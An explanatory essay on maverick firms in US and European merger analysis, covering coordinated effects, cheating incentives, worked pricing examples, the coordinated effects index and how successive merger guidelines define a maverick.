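# Maverick Firms in Merger Analysis, and Whether an AI Agent Could Play the Same Role

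## What coordinated effects are and where the idea of a maverick came from

In merger law, a maverick is a firm that prevents or limits coordination because it has more reason than its rivals to depart from it. Firms in a market coordinate when each competes less hard than it could because it expects the others to hold back too. Competition authorities care about mavericks because a merger that removes one may raise prices for every buyer in the market, including those who never dealt with the firm. The idea developed in United States merger policy between the 1960s and 2002, and authorities in Europe and Australia have also used it. A related question is whether one unusual AI agent could have the same effect on a group of AI agents, which are programs that set prices or bargain on someone's behalf.

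### Why authorities review mergers before they happen

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main U.S. merger statute, prohibits a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition." The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. Werden (2024) explains that the case law requires these agencies to establish a reasonable probability of harm, so they have compared the most likely future with the merger to the most likely future without it.

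Predictions of this kind are shaky. Even so, the antitrust economists Baker and Shapiro (2007), in *Reinvigorating Horizontal Merger Enforcement*, rejected the alternative of letting firms merge and going to court later if prices rise. Buyers might pay too much in the meantime, and the merged firm would adjust its conduct with the coming review in mind. Once two companies have combined their assets, separating them often costs much more than stopping the deal would have, and it may fail to restore competition. Businesses would also dislike the uncertainty about completed deals. The drawback of reviewing mergers beforehand is that in many cases, perhaps most, neither the government nor the merging firms can prove conclusively what will happen.

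A merger between competitors can do harm in two ways. Suppose two makers of expensive ice cream merge. Before the merger, a maker that raised its price lost some customers to the other brand. Afterwards those customers still switch, but their money stays inside the company, so a price rise that used to lose money may now be profitable. Economists call the resulting harm a unilateral effect, because the merged firm gains by raising its own prices whatever its rivals do. The size of the effect depends mainly on the diversion ratio (the fraction of one product's lost sales that the other product captures) and the profit margin on those captured sales. Rivals may raise their prices in turn, but each does so as its own best response, without relying on the others to refrain from undercutting it.

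Coordinated effects are harm from a merger that makes it easier for the remaining firms to compete less by anticipating or matching one another. The merged firm cannot cause this harm alone. Ordover explains in *Coordinated Effects in Merger Analysis* that enough firms in the industry must conclude that less competition is better for them and then manage to act on that belief. Unilateral effects may not raise prices to the monopoly level, and any further increase comes from coordination. Ordover also warns that coordinated-effects cases rely much more on qualitative evidence than unilateral-effects cases, in which economists can simulate a price increase, sometimes to the second decimal point. This makes the outcome of coordinated-effects cases in court harder to predict.

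### Why cartel law misses most tacit coordination

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against cartels, applies to agreements. If executives meet and fix a price, there is an agreement for prosecutors to prove. In tacit coordination, firms compete less aggressively by watching and responding to each other, without an agreement. A firm that cancels a planned discount because it expects its rivals to match the lower price within days has not agreed to anything, and a court could hardly order it to set prices as though it had no rivals.

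The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 3*, part of the merger guidelines that the two agencies issued in 2023, explains that section 1 often cannot reach tacit coordination, so the agencies use the Clayton Act to prevent market structures that make it easy. Merger control is therefore the main defense, and it is largely preventive because the law offers little remedy once a few firms have settled into tacit coordination. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) notes that European law has dealt with the same problem under the name of collective dominance.

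### What a coordinating group has to manage

These firms face a prisoner's dilemma. All of them earn more if all keep prices up, but each earns even more by undercutting the others while they hold their prices. If they competed only once, they would all undercut. When they compete repeatedly, they have a reason not to, because a firm that cheats today may suffer for it later. In *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review*, a speech he gave as a senior Justice Department official, Kolasky (2002) credits a 1964 article by the economist George Stigler with identifying what firms must do to keep prices up together: reach an understanding, detect cheating and punish it. They must also keep outsiders from undermining the higher prices.

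Firms find it hard to reach an understanding when they aren't allowed to talk to each other. The terms of coordination, meaning the price, market shares or other restraint that the group keeps to, can be quite simple. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *1992 Merger Guidelines* (1992) mention a common price, fixed price differences, stable shares and a division of customers or territories, and note that imperfect terms can still harm consumers. But firms whose costs differ prefer different terms. In Ordover's example, two firms both prefer a price of 90 cents to one of 50 cents, but disagree about whether 90 cents is better than $1.10.

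Complicated pricing makes the task even harder. In the early 2000s the FTC examined rival plans to merge large cruise lines, and Ordover, who worked on the matter, describes the search for a group of passengers whose fares the lines could have raised together. Cruise lines reprice berths constantly, since an unsold berth earns nothing once the ship has left. The search covered more than 100 gigabytes of price data but found no simple pattern for any group, whether early bookers, frequent cruisers or buyers of the better cabins. The FTC voted three to two to close the investigation, and the lack of a pattern was a key reason.

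Rivals can detect cheating more easily when they can see each other's prices. Sellers who cannot see them have to infer cheating from their own sales, and a drop in sales may only mean that demand was weak. When orders are small and frequent and prices are visible, a cheat has little to gain before the others find out. A large long-term contract is more tempting because one secret discount can win a lot of business at once. The Justice Department and the FTC now count pricing algorithms among the things that can make rivals' behavior easier to observe.

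Punishment can simply be a period of ordinary competition. This also hurts the firms doing the punishing, so the threat deters cheating only if they would find it worthwhile to carry out once someone had cheated. They also have to time it well, because a firm that cuts its price too soon may look like a cheat itself, while one that waits too long encourages more cheating.

Firms outside the group can undo this coordination. If new sellers can enter quickly, a high price attracts them and does not last. A fringe firm undercuts the group's high price but is too small to bring that price down, so the group can ignore the firm as long as it cannot expand much.

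### The incentive constraint

The choice between keeping to the terms and cheating has a standard formula. Let K be the profit that a firm earns each period by keeping to the terms, D its profit in the one period in which it cheats unnoticed, and P its profit in every period after that, while its rivals punish it. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping to the terms for good is worth K + δK + δ²K and so on, which adds up to K/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth D now, and then P in every period from the next one onward. The firm keeps to the terms if

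K/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ).

This incentive constraint requires that the firm earn at least as much by keeping to the terms as by cheating and being punished. When D > K > P, it is equivalent to δ ≥ (D − K)/(D − P), so a firm with a lower δ cheats.

Firms in the same market can have different thresholds, as an invented example shows. A large supplier on yearly contracts makes $1,000,000 a year under the terms, $1,800,000 in a year of cheating and $400,000 a year under punishment. Its threshold is 800,000/1,400,000, or about 0.57. A smaller supplier with idle plant makes $500,000, $1,500,000 and $200,000 in the same three cases, so its threshold is about 0.77. If both have a δ of 0.7, the large supplier keeps to the terms and the small one cheats. (A δ of 0.7 would be low if it reflected only a year's interest, but it can also reflect the chance that the market will not last.) If rivals take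 two years instead of one to notice cheating, the large supplier's threshold rises to about 0.76, and it cheats too.

Ordover notes that economists often use "maverick" to mean the most impatient firm, the one with the lowest δ. In the example, both suppliers are equally patient, and idle capacity makes one of them the maverick. Some firms would refuse to coordinate at any δ, because they earn at least as much from competing as from the terms offered.

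If read as a forecast, the formula predicts collusion in far too many cases. Suppose n identical firms share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit for one period, and competition then eliminates everyone's profit. The threshold for δ is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.99 for a hundred. Firms that reset their prices every day easily have a δ above 0.99 from one day to the next, so in the model a hundred of them could hold the monopoly price. Ordover calls a similar result plainly unreasonable. The main things the model leaves out are the difficulty of finding common terms and the difficulty of telling cheating from bad luck.

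Records of real cartels also suggest that economists can identify the conditions coordination needs more confidently than they can predict when it will happen. Kolasky reports a study by Andrew Dick, a Justice Department economist, of 111 American export cartels that a 1918 statute exempted from antitrust law. Cartels formed more often in industries where entry was slow and contracting was cheap, as Stigler's theory predicts, but the correlation was fairly weak.

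### What makes a firm a maverick

A hypothetical small town has four gas stations. Three have busy pumps and post nearly the same price. The fourth belongs to a supermarket, has idle pumps, and makes money on the groceries that drivers buy there. A high gas price suits the three, but at that price the supermarket would lose both gas and grocery customers. It therefore keeps its price low, and the others cannot go far above it without losing customers. If the owner of one of the three buys the supermarket's station, the new owner has less reason to keep its price low, because some of the drivers the low price attracts would otherwise have filled up at the owner's other station.

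Definitions of a maverick differ. The 1992 guidelines describe firms with a greater economic incentive to deviate than most of their rivals have. Baker and Shapiro define a maverick more narrowly, as a firm that is nearly indifferent between coordinating and cheating and therefore keeps coordination from becoming more effective. Such a firm can go along with the group and still be its maverick, because the others have to settle for terms it will accept. Both definitions depend on the firm's incentives, and a reputation for aggressive behavior counts only as evidence of them.

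### From market shares to mavericks

In early US merger law, the size of the merging firms mattered much more than their behavior. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that courts must stop a merger that produces a firm with an undue share of the market and significantly raises concentration, unless evidence clearly shows that harm is unlikely. Lawyers call this the structural presumption. In 1966 the Court applied it to the merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains, Von's and a rival, that together had 7.5 percent of sales in an area with more than 3,500 single-store grocers. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in dissent that "the Government always wins" was the only consistent pattern he could find in the merger cases of the time.

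The U.S. Department of Justice's *1968 Merger Guidelines* (1968) turned the approach into a table of market shares. Where the four largest firms held about 75 percent of a market, the Department would ordinarily challenge a merger between two firms with 4 percent each. The guidelines also covered cases the table would miss, including the purchase of an unusually "disturbing" or "disruptive" competitor, which would now be called a maverick. The Department's *1982 Merger Guidelines* (1982) included an "unusually disruptive and competitive influence" in a list of factors that mattered most when a case was otherwise close.

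By then the presumption was losing force. Economists had come to doubt that concentration alone showed a lack of competition, since a firm may be large and profitable because it is efficient, and a few sellers will not necessarily collude. In *General Dynamics* (1974) the Supreme Court let two coal producers rebut the presumption by showing that past sales overstated the future strength of the acquired company, which had few reserves left to sell. Lower courts built on that decision. In *Baker Hughes* (1990) the federal appeals court in Washington called evidence of concentration merely "a convenient starting point for a broader inquiry."

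The agencies had little guidance on what a broader inquiry into coordinated effects should look for. Kolasky conceded that theory and data gave little basis for judging whether the loss of one firm makes coordination more likely, except perhaps when a merger reduces three firms to two. The 1992 guidelines had mentioned maverick firms and stated that buying one could make coordination more likely or more complete. Over the following decade, however, the agencies relied increasingly on unilateral effects and brought fewer cases about coordination.

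In *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, Baker (2002) proposed to rebuild the analysis of coordinated effects around the maverick, the firm that holds prices down when coordination is incomplete. The article grew partly out of his preparation to testify for the Justice Department against an alliance between Northwest Airlines and Continental, and its extended example is the US airline industry. As Kolasky summarizes the argument, the loss of a maverick is likely to help the remaining firms coordinate unless another firm can take over its role, while the loss of any other firm is unlikely to. A merger might also create a maverick, such as by cutting a firm's costs, so the idea can help merging firms as well as the government.

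Baker wanted to keep the structural presumption, and he gave it a new justification for cases in which nobody can tell which firm is the maverick. Baker and Shapiro later calculated the odds. If one of n significant firms is the maverick and two of them merge at random, the chance that the merger involves the maverick is 2/n, or one half with four firms. They argue that the true odds are higher, because firms that stand to gain from coordination have a motive to buy the maverick in particular. With four firms, the case for a presumption depends on that argument, because an even chance is not yet "more likely than not"; with three, the random chance is already two in three. The calculation also assumes that coordination is feasible in the market and that a single firm is holding it back, which the government would first have to make plausible.

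Judging a merger on this ground starts with how one firm can limit the price that a whole group charges, and how the merger would change that firm's incentives. The guidelines set the legal test. There must also be evidence that the firm really is a maverick, and US court decisions and European and Australian cases indicate how much evidence is enough. The same approach can then be applied to AI agents, starting with what happens when different kinds of agents set prices against each other, and then asking whether an unusual or fast-improving agent would disrupt a group that coordinates on the terms it offers to outsiders.

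## How one firm can limit the price a whole group charges

Each firm in a coordinating group has a highest price it will stick to, and the group can charge no more than the lowest of these prices. Baker built his analysis of mergers on this point. When the price is between the competitive and monopoly levels, the maverick is the firm closest to cheating, and it may be what keeps the price from rising further.

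If a merger removes the reason to cheat for the firm with the lowest limit, the group's price can rise to the next-lowest limit. If two other firms merge, the limit stays the same. The size of the harm depends on the gap between the two lowest limits. If one firm would cheat above $30 and another above $35, buying out the first raises the price by at most $5.

The group also has to find its limit without talking about it. Miller et al., in *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers*, model one way to do this. A leader announces a nonbinding markup over the prices the firms would set independently, and its followers then adopt it. A leader that expects one follower to cheat at $31 has good reason to announce $30.

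### A worked example

Suppose four firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make. At a price of p dollars, buyers take 100 − p units each period, so the firms' combined profit is p(100 − p), which is highest at the monopoly price of $50. Firms A, B and D can each make 100 units a period, and each has 30 percent of sales. Firm C can make 35 units and has 10 percent. Every firm has a discount factor of 0.8. If a firm cheats, the price drops to zero in the next period and stays there. The threat is believable because each large firm can supply every buyer at that price, so no firm could gain by charging more.

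At a price of p, C earns 0.1p(100 − p) each period by keeping to the terms. With a discount factor of 0.8, a steady income is worth 1/0.2, or five, times one period's profit. If C cheats, it sells all 35 units at a shade under p and earns about 35p, once. Dividing both sides of its incentive constraint by p gives

0.1(100 − p)/0.2 ≥ 35,

so C keeps to the terms only if p ≤ 30.

C can sell 35 units by cheating once, so it needs to sell at least a fifth of that, 7 units, in each period it holds back. C's share is a tenth of the market, so buyers must take at least 70 units in all, and they take 70 at a price of $30. At a higher price, buyers take fewer units and C's share falls below 7, but C could still sell 35 by cheating.

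By contrast, a large firm such as A can take the whole market for one period if it cheats, so it needs a fifth of the market to make holding back worthwhile. A has 30 percent, so it will keep to any price. A, B and D would prefer $50, but C would undercut them, so the four settle at $30 and together earn $2,100 a period instead of $2,500.

If B buys C, the merged firm has 40 percent of sales. It could take the whole market by cheating, as B could before, but it needs only 20 percent of sales for keeping to the group's price to be more profitable. It now owns C's idle plant but would lose too much by using it to undercut the others, so the group can hold the price at $50. The sellers gain $400 a period. Buyers lose $1,200, because they pay $20 more on each of the 50 units they still buy and go without another 20 units that they valued at more than $30.

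If A buys B instead, the merged firm has 60 percent of sales, but C faces the same choice as before, so the price stays at $30. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, would rank the two deals the other way round, because it rises by 1,800 points when A buys B and by only 600 when B buys C. Simulations in *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) point in a similar direction, as a stricter presumption against mergers in concentrated markets does not appear to make coordinated effects easier to detect.

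The firms' own gains differ too. A and B together earn $1,260 a period whether they merge or not. B and C earn $840 apart and $1,000 together, so B can afford to pay more for C than C is worth on its own. This fits the argument that firms with something to gain from coordination will target the maverick in particular. But once B has bought C, A and D each earn $120 more a period without having paid anything, so each large firm might prefer to wait for one of the others to buy C.

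The result is sensitive to the numbers assumed in the example, and no authority can measure a firm's patience as finely as the calculation requires. With a discount factor of 0.86, C would keep to the monopoly price and would not be a maverick, while with 0.75 its limit would drop to $12.50.

The same threat of a price war would support any price from zero to $30, so $30 is not a forecast. A group that had drifted to $25 because it had no leader might stay there after C was gone. Asker and Nocke (2021), in their survey *Collusion, Mergers, and Related Antitrust Issues*, judge the predictive power of collusion theory to be poor. Baker's argument therefore needs evidence that the firms are coordinating and that this particular firm is holding the price down. Baker (2020) later distinguished deliberate coordination from higher prices that arise as firms merely react to one another. The argument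 here covers only deliberate coordination, because it depends on the threat of a price war.

### Which traits bring a firm close to cheating

*Endogenous Maverick Behavior* (Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel, 2020) lists the traits that economists usually associate with mavericks: unusually low costs, excess capacity, an ability to expand in secret, and impatience. Each trait changes one side of C's comparison.

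A firm's spare capacity raises its gain from cheating. If C could make only 25 units instead of 35, it would need to sell 5 units a period to stay with the group, and a tenth of the market provides that at $50. So C's ten extra units of spare capacity lower the price the group can charge from $50 to $30. The other firms' spare capacity has the opposite effect, because they need it to flood the market after someone cheats. If A, B and D were already producing at full capacity, they could hardly punish C.

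A firm with a small share of sales has less to lose from a price war, but this matters only if the firm can also sell more. A firm with 10 percent of sales and just enough capacity to supply them could take almost no extra customers by undercutting the group's price.

A low-cost firm prefers a lower common price. Facing the same demand, a firm with no production costs would choose $50, and one that pays $20 a unit would choose $60. A low-cost firm also loses much less in a price war. Suppose that A, B and D had costs of $10 a unit, so that a war brought the price down only to about $10. C, still with no production costs, could sell its 35 units just under that price and make nearly $350 a period. A 10 percent share of the market at the monopoly price would give it only $250, so with that share C would refuse to coordinate at any price.

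A firm that plans to grow will oppose terms that freeze market shares. Suppose C adds capacity but the group still expects it to keep to a tenth of sales. At a capacity of 40 units, C's price limit falls to $20 and its profit under the terms falls from $210 a period to $160. At 45 units the limit is $10 and the profit is $90, and at 50 units both are zero. Adding capacity therefore makes sense only if C intends to compete for customers or expects the others to let it have more of them.

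These traits alone are a poor guide to identifying a maverick. Kwoka and colleagues point out that every industry has a firm with the lowest costs and many industries have excess capacity at times, yet not every industry has a recognized maverick. Whether a firm is a maverick depends on how its opportunities to sell more compare with what the group's terms allow it.

### Mavericks and fringe firms

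A small firm that undercuts its larger rivals may be only a fringe firm. Suppose A, B and D coordinate while an outsider with a capacity of 5 units sells all 5 just below the group's price. The three are left with demand of 95 − p, and their best price is $47.50. They lose a little and can ignore the outsider.

They cannot treat C in the same way. If C stayed outside and sold its 35 units just below their price, they would face demand of 65 − p. Their best price would be $32.50, and together they would make about $1,056 a period, even if none of them ever cheated. With C inside the group at $30, they make $1,890. They therefore do better by accepting the price that C will keep to, so C sets the price for the whole group even though it makes only a tenth of the sales.

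Scheffman and Coleman (2003), in *Quantitative Analyses of Potential Competitive Effects from a Merger*, similarly distinguish a maverick from a fringe of small firms. A maverick matters much more to competition than its market share would suggest. Its rivals expect it to expand and undo the effect of any cut in their output, so they do not cut. In the standard fringe model, one dominant firm faces many small ones and can raise the price by cutting its output, as long as they expand by less than it cuts.

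A fringe of small firms can still protect buyers. Scheffman and Coleman note that if these firms could expand without limit at constant cost, the dominant firm could not raise the price at all. But none of them would then be a maverick, because the others could take the place of any one that was lost.

Scheffman and Coleman also require proof that the maverick's incentives will change after the merger. In the example, C's incentives change because B has sales of its own to protect. If a company with no other sales in the market bought C and ran it as before, the limit would still be $30.

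### Buying off a maverick

A, B and D can reach a price of $50 without buying C by letting it have more customers. At $50 buyers take 50 units, and C needs to sell 7 of them, a 14 percent share, to agree to that price. C's profit rises from $210 to $350 a period. The others together give up four percentage points of the market but earn $2,150 instead of $1,890.

The more C expands, the more such a deal is worth to its rivals:

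| C's capacity | C's price limit at a 10% share | Profit of A, B and D at that price | Share C needs to accept $50 | Profit of A, B and D at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | $30 | $1,890 | 14% | $2,150 |
| 40 | $20 | $1,440 | 16% | $2,100 |
| 45 | $10 | $810 | 18% | $2,050 |
| 50 | $0 | $0 | 20% | $2,000 |

A maverick may hold a price down for long even when every firm could gain from a higher one because, according to Baker, firms in a coordinating group "may be unable to compensate each other directly." A cash payment to a rival for holding back would be evidence of an agreement that cartel law prohibits. Giving up customers to the rival leaves less evidence, but it is hard to arrange without talking. A, B and D would each prefer that the others gave up the customers. When C's sales rise, the others have to decide whether it is taking the share they meant it to have or cheating. If C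 gains share by threatening to undercut the others, other firms may make the same threat.

So how much a maverick limits the group's price depends on how hard this bargain is to strike. A cartel whose members meet and can set quotas might strike it easily, but a group that coordinates tacitly may never do so. The conclusion that nothing changes when A buys B also needs a qualification. C's limit at a 10 percent share is the same after that merger, but only two firms are left to settle who gives up the four points, which might make the bargain possible.

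In the model by Kwoka and colleagues, by contrast, a small firm with low costs starts out as a maverick and becomes cooperative as it grows. Demand at price p is 1 − p. A large incumbent has a unit cost of 0.2 and can supply the whole market, while an entrant has no costs but limited capacity, K. If the entrant acts independently, it sells everything it can make, and the incumbent charges the remaining buyers the price that maximizes its own profit, (1.2 − K)/2. If the two cooperate, they charge 0.6 and divide their combined profit in proportion to output.

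An entrant with a capacity of 0.1 earns 0.055 by acting independently and 0.045 by cooperating. As it grows, its own output pushes the price down, so above a capacity of 0.20 it earns more by cooperating. Two incumbents that compete with each other would charge less than a single incumbent, so the entrant would earn less by acting independently and would switch to cooperating at a capacity of 0.08.

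The two results are compatible because the entrant in this model always sells all it can make, so its share under cooperation grows with its capacity. C becomes more disruptive because its capacity grows without any increase in its share. If C had 50 units of capacity and 20 percent of sales, it too would keep to the monopoly price.

However, the entrant's independent phase comes entirely from the rule for dividing profit. When the firms pool their profit, the entrant gives part of its cost advantage to the incumbent. If each firm kept what it earned on its own sales, an entrant with a capacity of 0.1 would make 0.06 by cooperating, and an entrant of any size would earn more by cooperating than by staying independent. Kwoka and colleagues acknowledge the division of profit as a limitation of the model. The model supports a narrower claim, that a low-cost firm may stay out of a group whose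 terms make it share its advantage.

They also offer some evidence from Southwest Airlines, probably the best-known maverick in the United States. Southwest's share of domestic passengers rose from about 10 percent in 1995 to nearly 20 percent in 2019. Its costs per seat mile were once about 30 percent below those of the older airlines, but by 2014 they were 7 percent below. Between 2007 and 2012 it cut nearly 10 percent of its domestic departures, and on a 2011 call with investors it said it would keep capacity flat or slightly lower, much as its larger rivals were promising.

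This looks like a maverick becoming less aggressive, but those years also included a deep recession, which might have led an airline to cut flights anyway. The evidence on fares is mixed. In 2009 and 2010 the older airlines charged 21 percent less on routes where Southwest had under a quarter of the market. On top of that 21 percent, they charged a further 8.9 percent less where Southwest had between a quarter and a half, or a further 7.4 percent less where it had between a half and three quarters. Where Southwest had more than three quarters, it held fares down only about as much as where it had under a quarter.

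### A definition that does not depend on traits

Loertscher and Marx (2021) define a maverick by what would happen without it. Their article, *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review*, shares its title with Kolasky's speech but is much more mathematical. They ask whether some of the firms in a market would all be willing to join a scheme to divide it up.

In *Incomplete Information and IO*, Loertscher and Marx (2020) model a buyer that asks several suppliers to bid. Each supplier knows its own cost but not the others'. They all bid unless some of them coordinate, in which case the group selects one member to bid on each contract and the rest hold back. Suppliers outside the group still compete. The members do not reveal their costs or pay each other, and can adjust only how often each one gets a turn to bid.

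A supplier that expects a profit of 10 under open bidding, and 30 whenever it is the selected bidder, will take part only if its turn comes more than a third of the time. Loertscher and Marx call this fraction its critical share. In general, if Πᵢ is supplier i's expected profit without coordination and Πᵢᴷ its expected profit when group K selects it, the critical share is Πᵢ/Πᵢᴷ. The turns have to add up to one, so the scheme can satisfy everyone only if the critical shares add up to less than one. The coordinated effects index measures how much room is left:

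CEI = 1 − the sum of the critical shares of the group's members.

If the index is above zero, the market is at risk of coordination by that group. A higher index leaves more room for a crude scheme, and near 1 the members could just take turns. A maverick is a supplier outside the group whose presence keeps the index at zero or below, and whose elimination would raise it above zero.

Suppose three suppliers, X, Y and Z, bid for a contract. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. The lowest bidder wins and receives the next-lowest bid, or $100 if nobody else has bid. If all three bid, each makes an average profit of $8.33 per contract. If X and Y coordinate by taking turns bidding against Z, whichever one bids makes an average of $16.67. X and Y each have a critical share of one half, so the index is zero and they gain nothing by coordinating. Without Z,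 X and Y would each average $16.67 if both bid and $50 when bidding alone. Their critical shares would fall to one third each, and the index would rise to 0.33.

Z is therefore a maverick, although it has the same prospects as X and Y and no unusual trait. It is a maverick only in relation to those two, since a different pair might coordinate. The definition also distinguishes eliminating Z from buying it, which discussions of mavericks tend to confuse. Eliminating Z removes its production, but a firm that buys Z can use that production. If X buys Z and can produce at whichever of the two costs is lower, the index is 0.46, even higher than if Z had disappeared. Loertscher and Marx find that in other markets buying a maverick can lower the index, so a merger that involves one does not always make coordination more likely.

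They also apply the test to the French audit industry in 2006. The four largest firms had critical shares of 13, 11, 10 and 9 percent, which leaves an index of 0.57. Mazars, the fifth-largest firm with 7.3 percent of revenue, was not a maverick by this definition because the market was already at risk with Mazars in it, although it might have looked like one. Ivaldi and colleagues had come to the same view in an earlier study.

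This definition and Baker's can classify the same firm differently. Loertscher and Marx test whether firms would rather coordinate than compete, not whether a firm that has joined would then cheat. In the four-firm example, competition brings the price to zero, so every firm would rather coordinate, however small its share. By the critical-share test, then, no firm would prevent coordination, yet C holds the price at $30 because it would cheat at any higher price. Baker's maverick can be a reluctant member of the group, whereas Loertscher and Marx count only firms outside the group as mavericks.

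Kwoka and colleagues object that the bidding model is specialized, that its probabilities are hard to use in practice, and that it does not carry over easily to standard models of oligopoly. But where suppliers do bid for contracts, an authority can calculate the index from market shares and an assumption about costs.

The index also brings out a conflict between the two kinds of harm a merger can do. According to Cornerstone Research's *Recent Advances in Economic Methodology for Coordinated Effects* (2023), the mergers that raise serious concern about coordinated effects can differ from those that raise concern about unilateral effects. Loertscher and Marx identify trade-offs between the two. They also find that coordination becomes more likely as the members of the group become more alike, which suggests how a trade-off can arise.

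A merger with a smaller unilateral effect can carry a greater risk of coordination. An example is the same kind of auction with one strong supplier, whose cost is the lower of two draws between $0 and $100, and three weak ones with a single draw each. The expected price under open bidding is $35. It rises to $40 if the strong supplier buys a weak one, but only to $36.67 if two weak suppliers merge. The merger of weak suppliers leaves two equally strong firms facing one weak outsider, and the index for those two is 0.33. After the other merger, the index for the enlarged strong firm and one of the remaining weak ones is 0.24.

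Cost savings can create the same conflict. Merging firms often defend a deal by citing savings that would bring a weaker firm level with the market leader. Such savings lower prices as long as the two firms compete, but they also make the firms more alike, which makes it easier for them to find a division of the market that satisfies both.

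## What the merger guidelines ask

Competition authorities can rarely calculate the price at which a firm would start to cheat, so they publish guidelines explaining what they look for instead. The guidelines that have shaped the use of the maverick concept since 1992 differ on whether the analyst must prove an incentive, a role in the market or a record of past conduct. In the United States, such guidelines reflect the agencies' enforcement policies but do not bind courts (Congressional Research Service, 2024), so an agency that satisfies its own test may still lose its case.

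### The 1992 test: an incentive to deviate

The 1992 U.S. guidelines defined a maverick as a firm with a greater incentive than most of its rivals to deviate from coordinated terms. They covered such firms in section 2.12, on how firms detect and punish cheating. For markets where many firms are short of capacity, the guidelines suggested gauging that incentive by dividing the extra sales a firm could profitably make by cheating by the sales it would have under the coordinated terms. The higher the ratio, the more likely the firm is to be a maverick.

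In the earlier example with four firms, buyers take 50 units at the monopoly price of $50. Firm C would sell 5 of them under the terms and could add 30 by cheating, six times its sales. Firm A would sell 15 and could add 35, a little over twice its sales. With a discount factor of 0.8, a firm cheats if it can add more than four times its sales, so C would cheat and A would not. Sales and capacity records are enough to rank the firms by this ratio, but the cutoff for cheating also depends on how patient the firms are and how quickly they notice cheating.

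Section 2.12 also covered a firm unusually able to expand in secret, for example by producing more for its own downstream business. A footnote extended the idea to markets where design or quality matters. A likely maverick in those markets is a firm whose product would appeal to many of its rivals' customers.

None of this required a history of low prices, so a plant that opened last month could qualify. A firm may have the strongest incentive to deviate even in a market where no firms are coordinating, so the agencies also examined whether conditions after the merger would help firms reach terms, detect cheating and punish it.

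### The 2010 test: a disruptive role

In 2010 the agencies moved their discussion of mavericks to a section on types of evidence and redefined a maverick as a firm that "plays a disruptive role in the market to the ..." Their examples included a firm threatening an established rival with a new technology or business model, a firm with an incentive to lead price cuts or resist price increases, a firm able to expand quickly using its existing capacity, and a firm that had often resisted the industry's norms of cooperation.

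The example about capacity is close to the 1992 test, while the one about resisting norms concerns a firm's past conduct. The definition no longer depended on coordination. A start-up with a better product disrupts a market whether or not the older firms are coordinating, and its loss may cause harm that doesn't come from coordination.

The 2010 guidelines also widened the meaning of coordination to include parallel accommodating conduct, in which firms have no prior understanding and do not threaten to punish anyone. Each firm responds to its rivals in its own interest, but the responses make price increases safer and price cuts less rewarding.

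Suppose two motels face each other across a road and have no costs. Each charges $40 a night and fills 80 rooms, earning $3,200. For each dollar a motel adds to its price, it loses two guests, one of them to the other motel. If the first motel raises its price to $44 while the second stays at $40, the first fills 72 rooms and earns $3,168, which is $32 less than before. But the second motel now has more demand, and its best price is $41. Once it charges $41, the first fills 73 rooms and earns $3,212, while the second earns $3,362. Both now earn more than they did at $40, although neither has promised or threatened anything.

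The first motel's increase pays only because the second one responds, so this is not a unilateral effect.

A maverick can also prevent this kind of coordination, but analysts cannot use the incentive constraint to identify it, because there are no terms to cheat on. Suppose the second motel belongs to a chain that advertises $40 a night everywhere. Keeping to that price costs the motel only $2 a night compared with charging $41, but makes the first motel's increase unprofitable. If a merger led the second motel to drop the chain's policy, the first could raise its price. To find such a firm, the analyst needs to know how it responds when others raise prices, and its idle capacity may be irrelevant.

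The agencies were likely to challenge a merger on coordination grounds if it significantly increased concentration, the market showed signs of vulnerability to coordinated conduct, and they had a credible basis for concluding that the merger might increase that vulnerability. They considered harm likely when a merger eliminated a maverick in a vulnerable market.

The concentration condition fits poorly with the idea of a maverick, whose effect on prices is out of proportion to its size. Under the 2010 guidelines, a merger that added less than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index ordinarily needed no further analysis. A firm with 25 percent of sales could buy a maverick with 1.9 percent and add only 95 points. The thresholds were not rigid, so the agencies could still investigate, but their case would start at a disadvantage.

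### The 2023 test: one of three primary factors

In *Guideline 3* of the current U.S. guidelines, the Department of Justice and the FTC give a shorter definition of a maverick, as a firm with "a disruptive presence in a market." They add that a maverick reduces the risk of coordination only as long as it keeps the incentives that make it disruptive. An analyst who has shown that a firm used to undercut its rivals must therefore also show that it still has reason to. A merger can do harm by eliminating the maverick or by significantly changing its incentives.

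Elimination of a maverick is one of three primary factors the agencies use to assess the risk of coordination. The others are a highly concentrated market and earlier attempts to coordinate, successful or not, by firms with a substantial share of the market. If any one is present, the agencies "may conclude" that the market is susceptible to coordination and that the merger materially increases the risk. They therefore no longer have to apply a concentration test before counting the loss of a small maverick against a merger.

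The July 2023 draft went further and had the agencies presume that a market was susceptible to coordination whenever any of the three factors was present. Under the final text, the agencies use their judgment, but they still presume susceptibility when a merger significantly increases concentration and leaves the market highly concentrated. The loss of a maverick can therefore support a case alone, but the agencies have not committed to always treating it as enough.

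The factor on earlier attempts to coordinate can overlap with the one on mavericks. If a firm twice refused to follow its rivals' price increases and the increases collapsed, its conduct is evidence of a disruptive presence, and the collapse may also be evidence of a failed attempt to coordinate. The agencies reason that firms would not have tried if coordination had looked too difficult, and that they may succeed once there are fewer rivals. Such failures therefore do little to show that the market is safe from coordination, especially if one of the merging firms caused them.

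The guidelines also list several secondary factors, which can show a meaningful increase in risk even when no primary factor is present. One is aligned incentives: the agencies consider whether a merger removes a firm whose incentives differ from those of most others in the market, or brings the incentives of one or both merging firms closer to those of the rest. Neither firm has to be a maverick. In the earlier auction example, two weak suppliers merged to match a strong one, which made coordination easier although neither had been disruptive. Firms that meet in several markets may also have aligned incentives, because each can compete less aggressively against the other in one market and expect the same in another.

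To illustrate different incentives, the agencies cite a firm with a small market share, which may gain more than others from winning new business. The four-firm example showed that this is true only if the firm has spare capacity, so an analyst who looked only at market share would wrongly treat many fringe firms as constraints on coordination.

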